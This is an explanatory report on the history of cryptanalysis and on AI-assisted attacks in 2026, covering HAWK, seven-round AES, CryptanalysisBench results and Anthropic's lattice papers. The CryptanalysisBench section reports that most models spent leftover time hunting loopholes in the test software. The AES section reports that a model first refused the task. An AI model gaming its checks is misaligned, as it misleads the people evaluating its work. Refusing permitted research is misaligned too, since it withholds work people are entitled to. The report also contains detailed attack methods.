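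Nobody could have recognised Kani's theorem as a danger in 1997, because the scheme it would break did not exist. Designers have since used the theorem to make SQIsign faster. SQIsign is an isogeny-based signature scheme that doesn't publish the same extra points, and NIST advanced it to a third round of evaluation in May 2026.

### Lattice reduction and knapsacks

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key schemes in 1978. The key's owner starts with a secret list in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 15. Anyone with this list can easily find which of its numbers make up a given total by repeatedly subtracting the largest that fits. The owner disguises the list by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder on division by 31, which gives the public list 3, 20, 26, 7.

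To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a stranger adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 36. The owner multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets the remainder 24 = 15 + 7 + 2. An eavesdropper must work out which of 3, 20, 26 and 7 add up to 36. This is a case of the knapsack problem, which in general is as hard as any problem in NP. But that doesn't guarantee that a disguised easy list is hard to solve, and the disguise turned out to be weak.

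The eavesdropper can use lattice reduction to expose the message by turning it into a short vector. The points of the form (a, b, c, d, 3a + 20b + 26c + 7d − 36e), where a to e are whole numbers, form a lattice. Setting a, c, d and e to 1 and b to 0 gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), which contains the message. This point and its mirror image are closer to the origin than any other lattice point except the origin itself.

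In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published LLL, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in a lattice. It repeatedly subtracts multiples of one vector from another and reorders them as they shrink. Chen (2024) notes in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that the vector LLL finds may be longer than the shortest by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. But in many knapsack lattices, the message vector is so much shorter than the others that LLL finds it anyway.

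The attacks came almost at once. In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the basic Merkle–Hellman scheme with a related algorithm of Hendrik Lenstra's, and Leonard Adleman used LLL against a variant. In 1983 Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko published the more general approach sketched above. Merkle still trusted a version that disguised the list several times, and offered $1,000 to anyone who could break it. Ernest Brickell did so in 1984. Knapsack schemes had attracted a lot of interest but little use, so few people had to replace them.

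LLL's inventors wanted to factor polynomials. Chen lists other uses outside cryptography, including integer programming and the first disproof of the Mertens conjecture, a nineteenth-century claim in number theory. Cryptographers also use lattice reduction to estimate how large keys in lattice schemes need to be.

### Logarithms in small characteristic

The discrete logarithm problem also arises in fields of small characteristic, which are number systems whose elements are polynomials with coefficients modulo a small prime, such as 2 or 3. Computers do arithmetic in these fields efficiently, and some elliptic curves over them support pairings, an operation that lets a sender encrypt a message using only the recipient's name or email address.

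An attacker in such a field collects relations between elements that have only small factors, much as the number field sieve does. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a way to get these relations with very little computation. Their method uses the fact that, over a field with q elements, x^q − x splits into factors of degree one. For example, with coefficients modulo 3, x³ − x equals x(x − 1)(x − 2). They described the larger field so that x^q also equals a simple fraction. One side of each relation then factors automatically, and the other has such low degree that it often factors too.

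To find the logarithm of a particular polynomial, they express it in terms of the logarithms of polynomials of at most half the degree, then do the same for each of those. Each halving multiplies the number of polynomials, but the number of halvings grows only logarithmically with the starting degree, so the total running time is quasi-polynomial.

Mathematicians had plenty of warning about these fields. Don Coppersmith showed in 1984 that fields of characteristic 2 were weaker than prime fields of similar size, and Joux announced a substantial improvement in February 2013, four months before the quasi-polynomial algorithm. Analysts then estimated that breaking one pairing scheme would take about 2^95 steps, rather than the 2^128 researchers had thought. In early 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel broke it completely. The scheme existed mainly in research papers and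 prototypes. The quasi-polynomial algorithm rested on unproved assumptions, and Kleinjung and Benjamin Wesolowski proved only in 2019 that such fields allow quasi-polynomial attacks.

The method did not carry over to the systems most people use, including Diffie–Hellman with large primes and X25519. Diffie–Hellman uses whole numbers modulo a large prime p, for which the corresponding identity has p factors, far too many to be useful. X25519 uses points on an ordinary elliptic curve, which have no useful equivalent of factoring. Alex Stamos and colleagues still warned at the Black Hat security conference in August 2013 of a small chance that RSA and classic Diffie–Hellman would be unusable within four or five years. Thirteen years later, nobody has published a practical break of either at recommended key sizes.

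### Chen's eight days

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted what he claimed was a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Each run of its nine-step procedure was meant to produce one exact linear equation in the secret numbers and the errors. Enough runs would give as many equations as unknowns, and ordinary algebra would then recover the secret.

Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called this "an extremely big deal" if correct, though both he and Chen said it did not quite break the main lattice-based systems. In learning with errors, all arithmetic is modulo a number q, and a larger q makes the problem easier if the errors stay the same size. With errors as small as those in Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, Chen's method needed q to be at least roughly n², where n is the number of unknowns. For n = 768 this is about 590,000, but Kyber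 uses q = 3,329.

On 16 April, Shmueli (2024), in *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, alleged an error in Chen's paper, but withdrew the note three days later. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the bug that invalidated the paper's claim, according to a note by Chen quoted in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024). The ninth step of the algorithm relied on a quantum state repeating with a certain period, but the state did not repeat that way.

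After the claim failed, a researcher named Zhang proposed a way to complete the algorithm. Apon (2025), in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, objected that the first version of this proposal could compute the answer only if it was already known.

### Simon's algorithm for the dihedral coset problem

Three researchers have published a proof that the algorithm behind Daniel Simon's August 2026 claim cannot work. In the dihedral coset problem, an algorithm must find a hidden number d. Each quantum sample combines two values, x and x + d, with a different random x each time. Measuring a sample directly reveals only one of the values, which gives no information about d, so an algorithm has to make many samples interfere with each other.

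Oded Regev had shown in 2004 how to do this given a fast solver for a version of the knapsack problem, which would erase leftover information that otherwise spoils the interference. Nobody has such a solver. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, proposed erasing the information in small groups without one.

Simon submitted the draft on 3 August and the archive released it on 6 August, according to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026). It "made everyone freak out for about a week", according to the podcast notes for *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026). *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how specialists checked the proof together on a public chat server, with Simon taking part. By 9 August they had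 found gaps in two of its main steps. Simon acknowledged that one step confused two probability distributions, and rewrote it. Daniel Apon replied the same night with a one-page counterexample to the new argument.

A gap in a proof leaves open whether the algorithm works. On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) showed in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that it does not. Each sample comes with an ordinary random number, called a label, that determines how the sample's interference depends on d. Simon's algorithm would behave almost identically if it received only the first third of each label's binary digits. Gupte and colleagues proved that this is too little information to guess even the last binary digit of d noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

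They also released Lean 4 code for the result. Bernstein (2026) summarised the result as showing that the computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), where n is roughly the number of binary digits in d. At n = 900 this is 2^100. One of the three, Seyoon Ragavan, had advised Simon on part of the original draft. Ivezic reports that Simon responded to the refutation in a note on 7 October and posted a revised paper the next day, but that the refutation still holds.

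Others had claimed to solve the problem before. Moore and Young submitted *A Quantum Polynomial-Time Solution to The Dihedral Hidden Subgroup Problem* on 19 February 2022 and had withdrawn it by 23 February.

### What the record can show

The last column of the table gives the time from publication until someone had demonstrated the attack or shown that the claim failed.

| Case | Date of the mathematics | Date of the attack or claim | Use of the scheme at the time | Time until settled |
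|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman knapsacks | About 1982 | 1982; repeated disguise, 1984 | Little used | Months |
| Pairings in small characteristic | February to June 2013 | Early 2014 | Research papers and prototypes | About eight months from the June algorithm to a full break |
| SIKE | 1997 | 30 July 2022 | NIST candidate; some web trials | Two days |
| Learning with errors (Chen) | April 2024 | 10 April 2024 | Related schemes close to becoming standards | Eight days; claim withdrawn |
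| Dihedral coset problem (Simon) | July 2026 | 6 August 2026 | Related schemes already standards | Nine days; algorithm refuted |

We can't estimate the chance that a new theorem will break a cipher from five cases chosen because they are famous. Nobody counts the theorems about elliptic curves that never led to an attack. NIST's competition gives a better sample, because the list of candidates was fixed in advance. Fifteen schemes entered its third round in 2020, and in 2022 researchers broke at least two of them, SIKE and the signature scheme Rainbow, with attacks that an ordinary computer could run. That is about one in seven, but these were young schemes that many experts were trying to break.

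RSA has a much longer record. Nobody has published a practical break of it at recommended key sizes in the 49 years since it was introduced in 1977. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1 in 51 chance of a published break in the next year. The rule treats every year alike, which is doubtful if AI systems greatly increase the effort that goes into attacks.

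An author's reputation is little help in judging a new claim, as Simon's case shows. Claus Schnorr, who made major improvements to lattice reduction, announced in 2021 that a new factoring method "destroys" RSA. The method was meant for ordinary computers, so Léo Ducas could test it with a program, and he found that it did not produce the relations it needed.

The published record also leaves out any break that a government found and kept secret, so both estimates understate how often schemes fail, by an unknown amount. The failure of Chen's and Simon's claims does not show that most secret claims would be wrong, because an organisation that keeps a break to itself can test it against real traffic and drop it if it fails. Kani's theorem and the SIDH protocol were both in print from 2011, so someone could have found the attack on SIKE and kept it secret years before Castryck and Decru published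 it.

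## What attacks on ciphers have AI systems found?

Apart from the theoretical lattice attack of November 2026, the best-documented examples are the July 2026 attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of AES. Anthropic's researchers developed these attacks with Claude Mythos Preview.

*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes two ways of applying machine learning to ciphers. In the older approach, researchers train a neural network on samples of plaintext, ciphertext or keys, then test whether it can recover a key or spot a pattern in encrypted data. Aron Gohr did this in 2019 for a shortened version of the cipher Speck. In the newer approach, a large language model analyzes the cipher's algorithm itself, much as a human cryptographer would.

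### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK disguises the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. In two dimensions, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate this grid, meaning that every point is a whole-number combination of them. The arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1) also generate it. Suppose the owner keeps the coordinates of the second pair secret and publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3.

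An attacker wants to find the combinations of length 1, which reveal the plain grid. The first arrow minus the second has squared length 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1. Twice the second minus the first has squared length 4 × 2 − 4 × 3 + 5 = 1. These can be found by trial and error in two dimensions, but the lattice in HAWK-512 has 1,024 dimensions, and every known method takes exponential time. Finding them is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem, the problem of turning one description of a lattice into another.

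To sign a message, the owner converts it into a target point and uses the secret description to find a nearby lattice point. Anyone can use the published numbers to check that the two points are close. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that signing is simple and fast because the owner works on the plain grid.

HAWK also has algebraic structure, which keeps its keys small. It groups coordinates into polynomials in which x^n counts as −1. With n = 4, replacing x with −x turns a + bx + cx² + dx³ into a − bx + cx² − dx³. The result is still a point of the plain grid, so the replacement is a symmetry of the grid. The disguised lattice must have a matching symmetry, but nobody had found a way to compute it from the public key.

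Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had earlier proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack. They reduced recovery of the secret key to finding a short vector in a lattice of roughly half the original dimension. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said at the time that their result did not affect HAWK.

The missing step appears in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by the Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis (2026). The paper shows that the symmetry is a shortest vector in another lattice, an n-dimensional one that anyone can compute from the public key. An existing method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, finds that vector by solving a series of smaller shortest-vector problems in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for HAWK-512. Van Gent and Pulles's method then recovers the key. The proof needs no unproved assumptions, but the smaller problems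 still take exponential time to solve.

| Version | Role | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Challenge for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 | 2^26, about 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^42, about 4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106 |

Straznickas and Weis's program recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server. The attack is still far from practical against HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the two versions proposed for use. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is roughly true of the dimension an attacker has to deal with, but it overstates the loss of security, because the exponent in the amount of computation required fell by only 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024.

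Larger keys would therefore have repaired the scheme. HAWK-1024 is still harder to break than HAWK-512 was supposed to be. But HAWK's main attraction was efficiency, and Ducas said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that a secure version would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

In May 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of its search for additional signature schemes, and HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a vendor's newsletter, reports that they did so about 17 hours after the attack was posted to NIST's mailing list, and that an outside cryptographer had confirmed the result within about five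 hours of the posting. The designers had already known about the attack since June, when Anthropic told them.

The attack did not extend to other schemes. Straznickas and Weis say that it does not work against Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, and that it would also have failed against some other number systems. *Beyond LWE* adds that the attack exploits HAWK's particular algebraic structure and does not affect the general lattice isomorphism problem.

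Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to use it. The human operator, who mostly helped organise the work, had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles 16 bytes at a time by repeating nearly the same round ten times. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the key. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

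Each extra round makes an attack take far more steps. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best earlier attacks at about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^99 for seven. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key, so an improvement at seven rounds is far from threatening the full cipher that people use.

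The 2^99 attack, from 2013, is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker first builds a huge table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce, then collects encryptions of chosen messages. Next, the attacker guesses the key bytes that affect the outer rounds, strips those rounds away and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. If the pattern is missing, the guess was wrong.

Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe how Mythos Preview removed the need to guess one of these bytes, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. The idea depends on how AES's designers built the S-box. They used division in a number system with only 256 elements, in which adding any element to itself gives zero. The table supplies 255 values of d. For each one, the attacker can calculate a matching value g from the ciphertexts, and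 the two are related by

g = s²/d + s,

where s is an unknown byte. Adding two of these equations cancels the s on its own and leaves g₁ + g₂ = s²(1/d₁ + 1/d₂). Dividing this by the sum for another pair cancels s² as well. The attacker can then compare the result with the table without knowing s. The model named this step a Möbius bridge.

The table and the ciphertexts list their values in different orders, so the comparison has to combine all the values in a way that ignores order. Doing this directly takes about 2^19 table lookups per guess, which would cancel the whole saving. The model found shortcuts that reduce this to about 2^8.6. The running time falls to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, depending on how one counts them, which makes the attack roughly 200 to 800 times faster.

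Nobody can run an attack of that size, so Nasr and Carlini timed its main components on a real processor. Based on those timings, the new attack is about 360 times as fast as the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times as fast when the older attack is given the same programming shortcuts. The second figure is the fairer measure of the new idea.

The attack still needs encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years to collect at a billion a second. This was already the attack's largest requirement, and Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that its overall complexity "has not improved". They also give a variant that balances data, time and memory, in which the largest of the three falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

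### Who did the work on AES?

Mythos Preview at first refused, but it agreed after a message told it that models need prompting because they assume the problem is impossible. It then rewrote its working instructions to search for new ideas. A researcher directed it to seven rounds and sent three more substantive prompts over about a day. These contained no mathematics and told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, keep the same target and aim for hard results.

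The key idea appeared three days later, and refining it took a few more days. By then the model had produced about a billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The record of its reasoning that Anthropic (2026) released includes a brief that cast the model as an "inventor" and asked for a whole new family of attacks on six-round AES.

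Nasr and Carlini say that the model discovered the improvements completely autonomously. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the project as a whole depended on people. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) points out that researchers built the system in which the model worked, and that the model did not choose to study AES or decide to publish.

Nasr and Carlini spent several hundred hours over a month checking and writing the paper, while the model took tens of hours to produce the core idea. They ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On seven-round AES-128, they used their knowledge of the key to skip two steps that no computer could perform, and the rest of the procedure recovered the key in all 50 trials. A formal proof in Lean covers only an idealised version of one claim, that wrong guesses rarely match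 the table. Patrick Derbez and Jérémy Jean, two of the three people who devised the 2013 attack, commented on an early draft.

Anthropic has also announced attacks on shortened versions of other ciphers, but as of July it had not published the details. The most striking is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Anthropic says its attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also claims a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, and gains of less than tenfold against Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1. These claims are unconfirmed, though outsiders could easily test the LEA and Serpent attacks if they had the code.

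### How original were the attacks?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the HAWK attack much more important than the AES result. He thinks the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and succeeds by applying well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He calls the AES result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts that it would achieve the full calculated speed-up in practice. Nasr and Carlini's timings show a real gain, though it is smaller than the upper end of the headline range.

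HAWK's designers and their colleagues make a similar point. Van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier because researchers already know what they are trying to reach. A human also reached similar results later that week.

This last fact is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic had announced its attack by then, and knowing that an attack exists makes it much easier to find. The rediscovery may not have been independent.

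The AES work is a clearer case. On 29 July, one day after Anthropic's release, a research archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, by four academics (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper also improves the 2013 attack by exploiting division in the S-box, and its ratios of differences resemble the Möbius bridge. The academics could hardly have done all that work in a day, so people were probably close to this result too.

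Other researchers tried to break HAWK in 2026. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) claimed a polynomial-time attack that depended on four unproved assumptions and had never been programmed. Saarinen (2026) implemented it in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* and found that the running time grew far faster than claimed. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption. Anthropic's attack was slower in theory than the one Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues claimed, but it came with a proof and a working program.

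The missing step in HAWK was harder to find than it may look in hindsight. Van Gent and Pulles knew that a suitable symmetry would be valuable, and HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found the symmetry in 60 hours with a non-specialist operator. The attacks are therefore better evidence of a drop in the expertise code-breaking requires than of AI inventing new kinds of mathematics. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because the $100,000 figures cover two projects that succeeded and Anthropic has not said how many others failed.

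### CryptanalysisBench

The benchmark CryptanalysisBench gives a better idea of how often models fail. It has 191 tasks, each built around a real cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes are unsuccessful candidates from four NIST competitions. In 49 tasks, somebody has already published a practical attack on the scheme. In nearly all of the other 142, Fluri and colleagues knew of none, so they also tested the models on weakened versions of those schemes, with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

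The model receives the scheme's source code and must write a program that defeats it. A separate environment holds the secret keys and answers only requests a real attacker could make, such as encrypting a chosen message. The testers then run the program again on fresh keys. Where a blind guess would be right half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by luck about once in 800 attempts.

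Each model had two hours per task and two attempts. The scores are for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and four other models.

| Model | Known breaks reproduced (of 49) | Other schemes broken at full strength | Other schemes broken in at least one version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 5.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 6.7% | 29 |
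| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 8.9% | 61 |

Together, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of these attacks, on SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design itself. Of the rest, ten exploited programming errors in the reference code and two exploited gaps in the written specification.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack on the 128-bit version of SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and detects tampering. This version skips an initial scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who requests one encryption of an empty message and one of a single block can work out the scheme's full internal state, then run the scrambling backwards to get the key.

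KINDI is a scheme for agreeing on keys. To guard against attacks, such schemes usually re-encrypt the decrypted value and check that the result matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time, because they had a proof that only one ciphertext could produce any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. Small changes to a ciphertext can leave the key unchanged, and an attacker who observes which changes do so can recover the secret. Fluri and colleagues believe that neither flaw was known before.

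A model may simply remember a published attack on the older schemes. Mythos 5 wrote during one task that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles. To test for this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many different public values, and it needs as few as 11 of them. Of six models tested, two succeeded with 25 values and none with 15 or fewer. All the successful attacks used simpler algebra, and no model reconstructed the published method. The result covers only one scheme, but it suggests that models are much better at applying standard techniques than at inventing new ones.

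Many attempts failed because the model ran out of time. No model broke SIKE within two hours, although Castryck and Decru's attack on it had been public for four years. With sixteen hours per task, Mythos 5 programmed that attack and finished in 8.9 hours, and its score on the known breaks rose from 42 to 47. It also solved 57 more tasks on the other schemes and their weakened versions. In about 49 of those, it had already found the weakness during the two-hour attempt.

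Other attempts failed because the model handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. When they could not break a full-strength scheme, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively, while Opus 4.8 usually tried a real attack and then reported that it had failed.

Models have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke nine of the 49 schemes with known attacks, while Mythos 5 broke 42. But the benchmark counts only attacks that run, so the new results on HAWK-512 and seven-round AES would score nothing. Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic. The team could not test GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because of those models' safeguards. Schneier on Security describes the findings as early results worth watching.

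### RSA-896

Claude also reportedly helped to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public list of challenges, in September 2026. The work reportedly relied on computing effort and involved no new algorithm. This claim is unconfirmed, as are reports of AI-assisted work at Google on factoring and 1,024-bit RSA.

Factoring RSA-896 with existing methods would pose no threat to the key sizes in common use. Researchers factored an 829-bit number in 2020 using about 2,700 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). By the usual formula for the number field sieve, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work, or roughly 18,000 core-years on similar equipment. A 1,024-bit key would need about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit key more than 30 billion times as much.

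### The results compared

| Result | Target | Novelty | Human share | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK key recovery | Candidate signature scheme | Missing step in a published line of attack | Earlier theory; choice of target; project management | Designers withdrew the scheme |
| Faster attack on AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | New way to avoid guessing one key byte in a 2013 attack | Choice of target; a few prompts; hundreds of hours of checking | None |
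| LEA key recovery (unconfirmed) | 13 of 24 rounds | Very large improvement, according to Anthropic | Choice of target; analysis incomplete in July | None on the full cipher |
| SpoC key recovery | Unsuccessful NIST candidate | Apparently unknown design flaw | Design of the test; analysis of the result | No known use of the scheme |
| KINDI key recovery | Unsuccessful NIST candidate | Apparently unknown error in a security proof | Design of the test; analysis of the result | No known use of the scheme |
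| Factoring of RSA-896 (unconfirmed) | One 896-bit challenge number | No new algorithm reported | Unclear | None on 2048-bit keys |

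## When does a faster algorithm on paper become a usable attack?

The resources needed for the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES are known for particular key sizes. By contrast, in October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms whose running times grow more slowly than those of earlier methods but which offer no advantage on inputs that people use.

Such results are asymptotic, meaning they compare running times as the input grows without limit. They guarantee that the new algorithm is faster on large enough inputs, but they don't give the size at which this happens. For example, a running time of n^O(log n) has an exponent of at most some fixed multiple of log n, and that multiple could be 1 or 1,000.

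An algorithm is galactic if it beats its rivals only on inputs too large for anyone ever to process. The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term. In a well-known example from 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which many experts believe is the best possible. Their original proof applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits. Writing down that digit count would take about 7 × 10^38 bits, far more than all the computers on Earth can store.

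### An invented example

Suppose the best known attack on a scheme takes 2^(0.3n) steps, and someone discovers another that takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²) steps. These formulas are made up. The last column of the table shows what would happen if later work cut the constant from 20 to 1.

| n | Old attack | New attack, constant 20 | New attack, constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^77 | 2^1,280 | 2^64 |
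| 1,024 | 2^307 | 2^2,000 | 2^100 |
| 12,300 | 2^3,690 | 2^3,692 | 2^185 |
| 65,536 | 2^19,661 | 2^5,120 | 2^256 |

With a constant of 20, the new attack becomes faster than the old one only near n = 12,300, where both need about 2^3,690 steps. Nobody could carry out either attack at that size, so the discovery would make no practical difference. With a constant of 1, the new attack is faster from about n = 190, where both take roughly 2^57 steps, which a thousand fast machines could finish in a few days. Both versions run in quasi-polynomial time, so the growth rate alone doesn't show whether an attack is usable.

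### Anthropic's lattice algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The most prominent describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The problems include some versions of module learning with errors, the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The running time appears in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers that had launched the day before.

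The running time depends on two numbers. ML-KEM's secret consists of several lists of 256 whole numbers. The length of each list is the ring degree, n, and the number of lists is the rank, k. ML-KEM-512 has two lists, ML-KEM-768 has three and ML-KEM-1024 has four. Apart from less important factors, the algorithm takes

n^(poly(k) × log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If k stays fixed, this is n^O(log n). Since n^(log₂ n) equals 2^((log₂ n)²), the exponent grows only with the square of the logarithm of n.

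Doubling the ring degree from 256 to 512 would raise (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, an increase of 27%, while the exponent of a conventional attack would roughly double. Designers who tried to strengthen a scheme by lengthening its lists would therefore gain much less protection against quantum computers than they expected.

The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add lists instead, and keep n at 256. If poly(k) grows at least as fast as k, doubling k at least doubles the exponent of the new algorithm. It also roughly doubles the exponent of a conventional attack. The theorem therefore gives an attacker no asymptotic advantage against the standards as their designers scale them.

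At real sizes, the attack would need an enormous number of operations. The Cryptography Incident Review Group used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate that number. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Otto (2026) points out in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that 2^1000 has 302 digits. A billion machines that each performed a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2^118 steps. NPR gave the figure as 2^1000 quantum bits, but the group estimated operations, and a quantum computer can perform many operations on the same bits.

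The Cryptography Incident Review Group nevertheless thinks it reasonable to expect a better version soon, but leaves open whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2^128 possible keys. To compete with existing attacks, researchers would have to cut the exponent from well over 1,000 to somewhere near 128, a reduction of more than 87%. The attack on HAWK-512, by comparison, cut that scheme's exponent by 28%.

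That comparison makes a practical version look remote but doesn't rule one out. For n = 256, (log₂ n)² is only 64, so an exponent above 1,000 means that the factors hidden by the notation multiply this by at least about 16. Later work often reduces such factors. Anthropic says it tested whether it could extend the method to threaten widely deployed schemes and found that it could not, but this is evidence only about the techniques its models tried.

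The proof has more support than Chen's or Simon's claims had when they appeared, because Anthropic released the Lean formalization of its main claims with it. One of the independent researchers who read the work in advance told NPR that it was a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated the cost but described the algorithm as Anthropic's claim and did not certify the proof.

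Some other schemes do increase the ring degree for security. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin observed that two efficient schemes of this kind, BFV and CKKS, rely on the affected problems. He called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". BFV and CKKS commonly use degrees between several thousand and 65,536, so the new algorithm improves relative to existing attacks as designers increase the degree. But at n = 32,768, (log₂ n)² is already 225, so the attack would still be impractical unless the hidden multiplier is well below 1.

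### What supports unstructured lattices?

Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. MeriTalk describes the four papers as showing how a solution to one lattice problem can help solve another, and refining estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links can increase confidence in a scheme. If any fast method for problem A would also solve problem B, then A is at least as hard as B, and every failed attempt to solve B quickly is a reason to believe A is hard.

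Anthropic also reported that it found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group treats this as meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, so the group wants AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts and how much effort each received.

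Unstructured lattices don't protect against every kind of advance. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum Target* (Ivezic, 2026) made this point in August about FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme that French and German authorities accept as a cautious choice. FrodoKEM relies on plain learning with errors, which research from 2018 had shown to be equivalent, for suitable parameters, to the extrapolated dihedral coset problem. This is a relative of the problem that Simon claimed to solve. A breakthrough on the extrapolated problem could therefore affect FrodoKEM as directly as ML-KEM. Anthropic's papers, which appeared after Ivezic wrote, contain evidence in favour of unstructured lattices that weakens his concern but doesn't remove it. A scheme from a different branch of mathematics would be a better safeguard against such a breakthrough.

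### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

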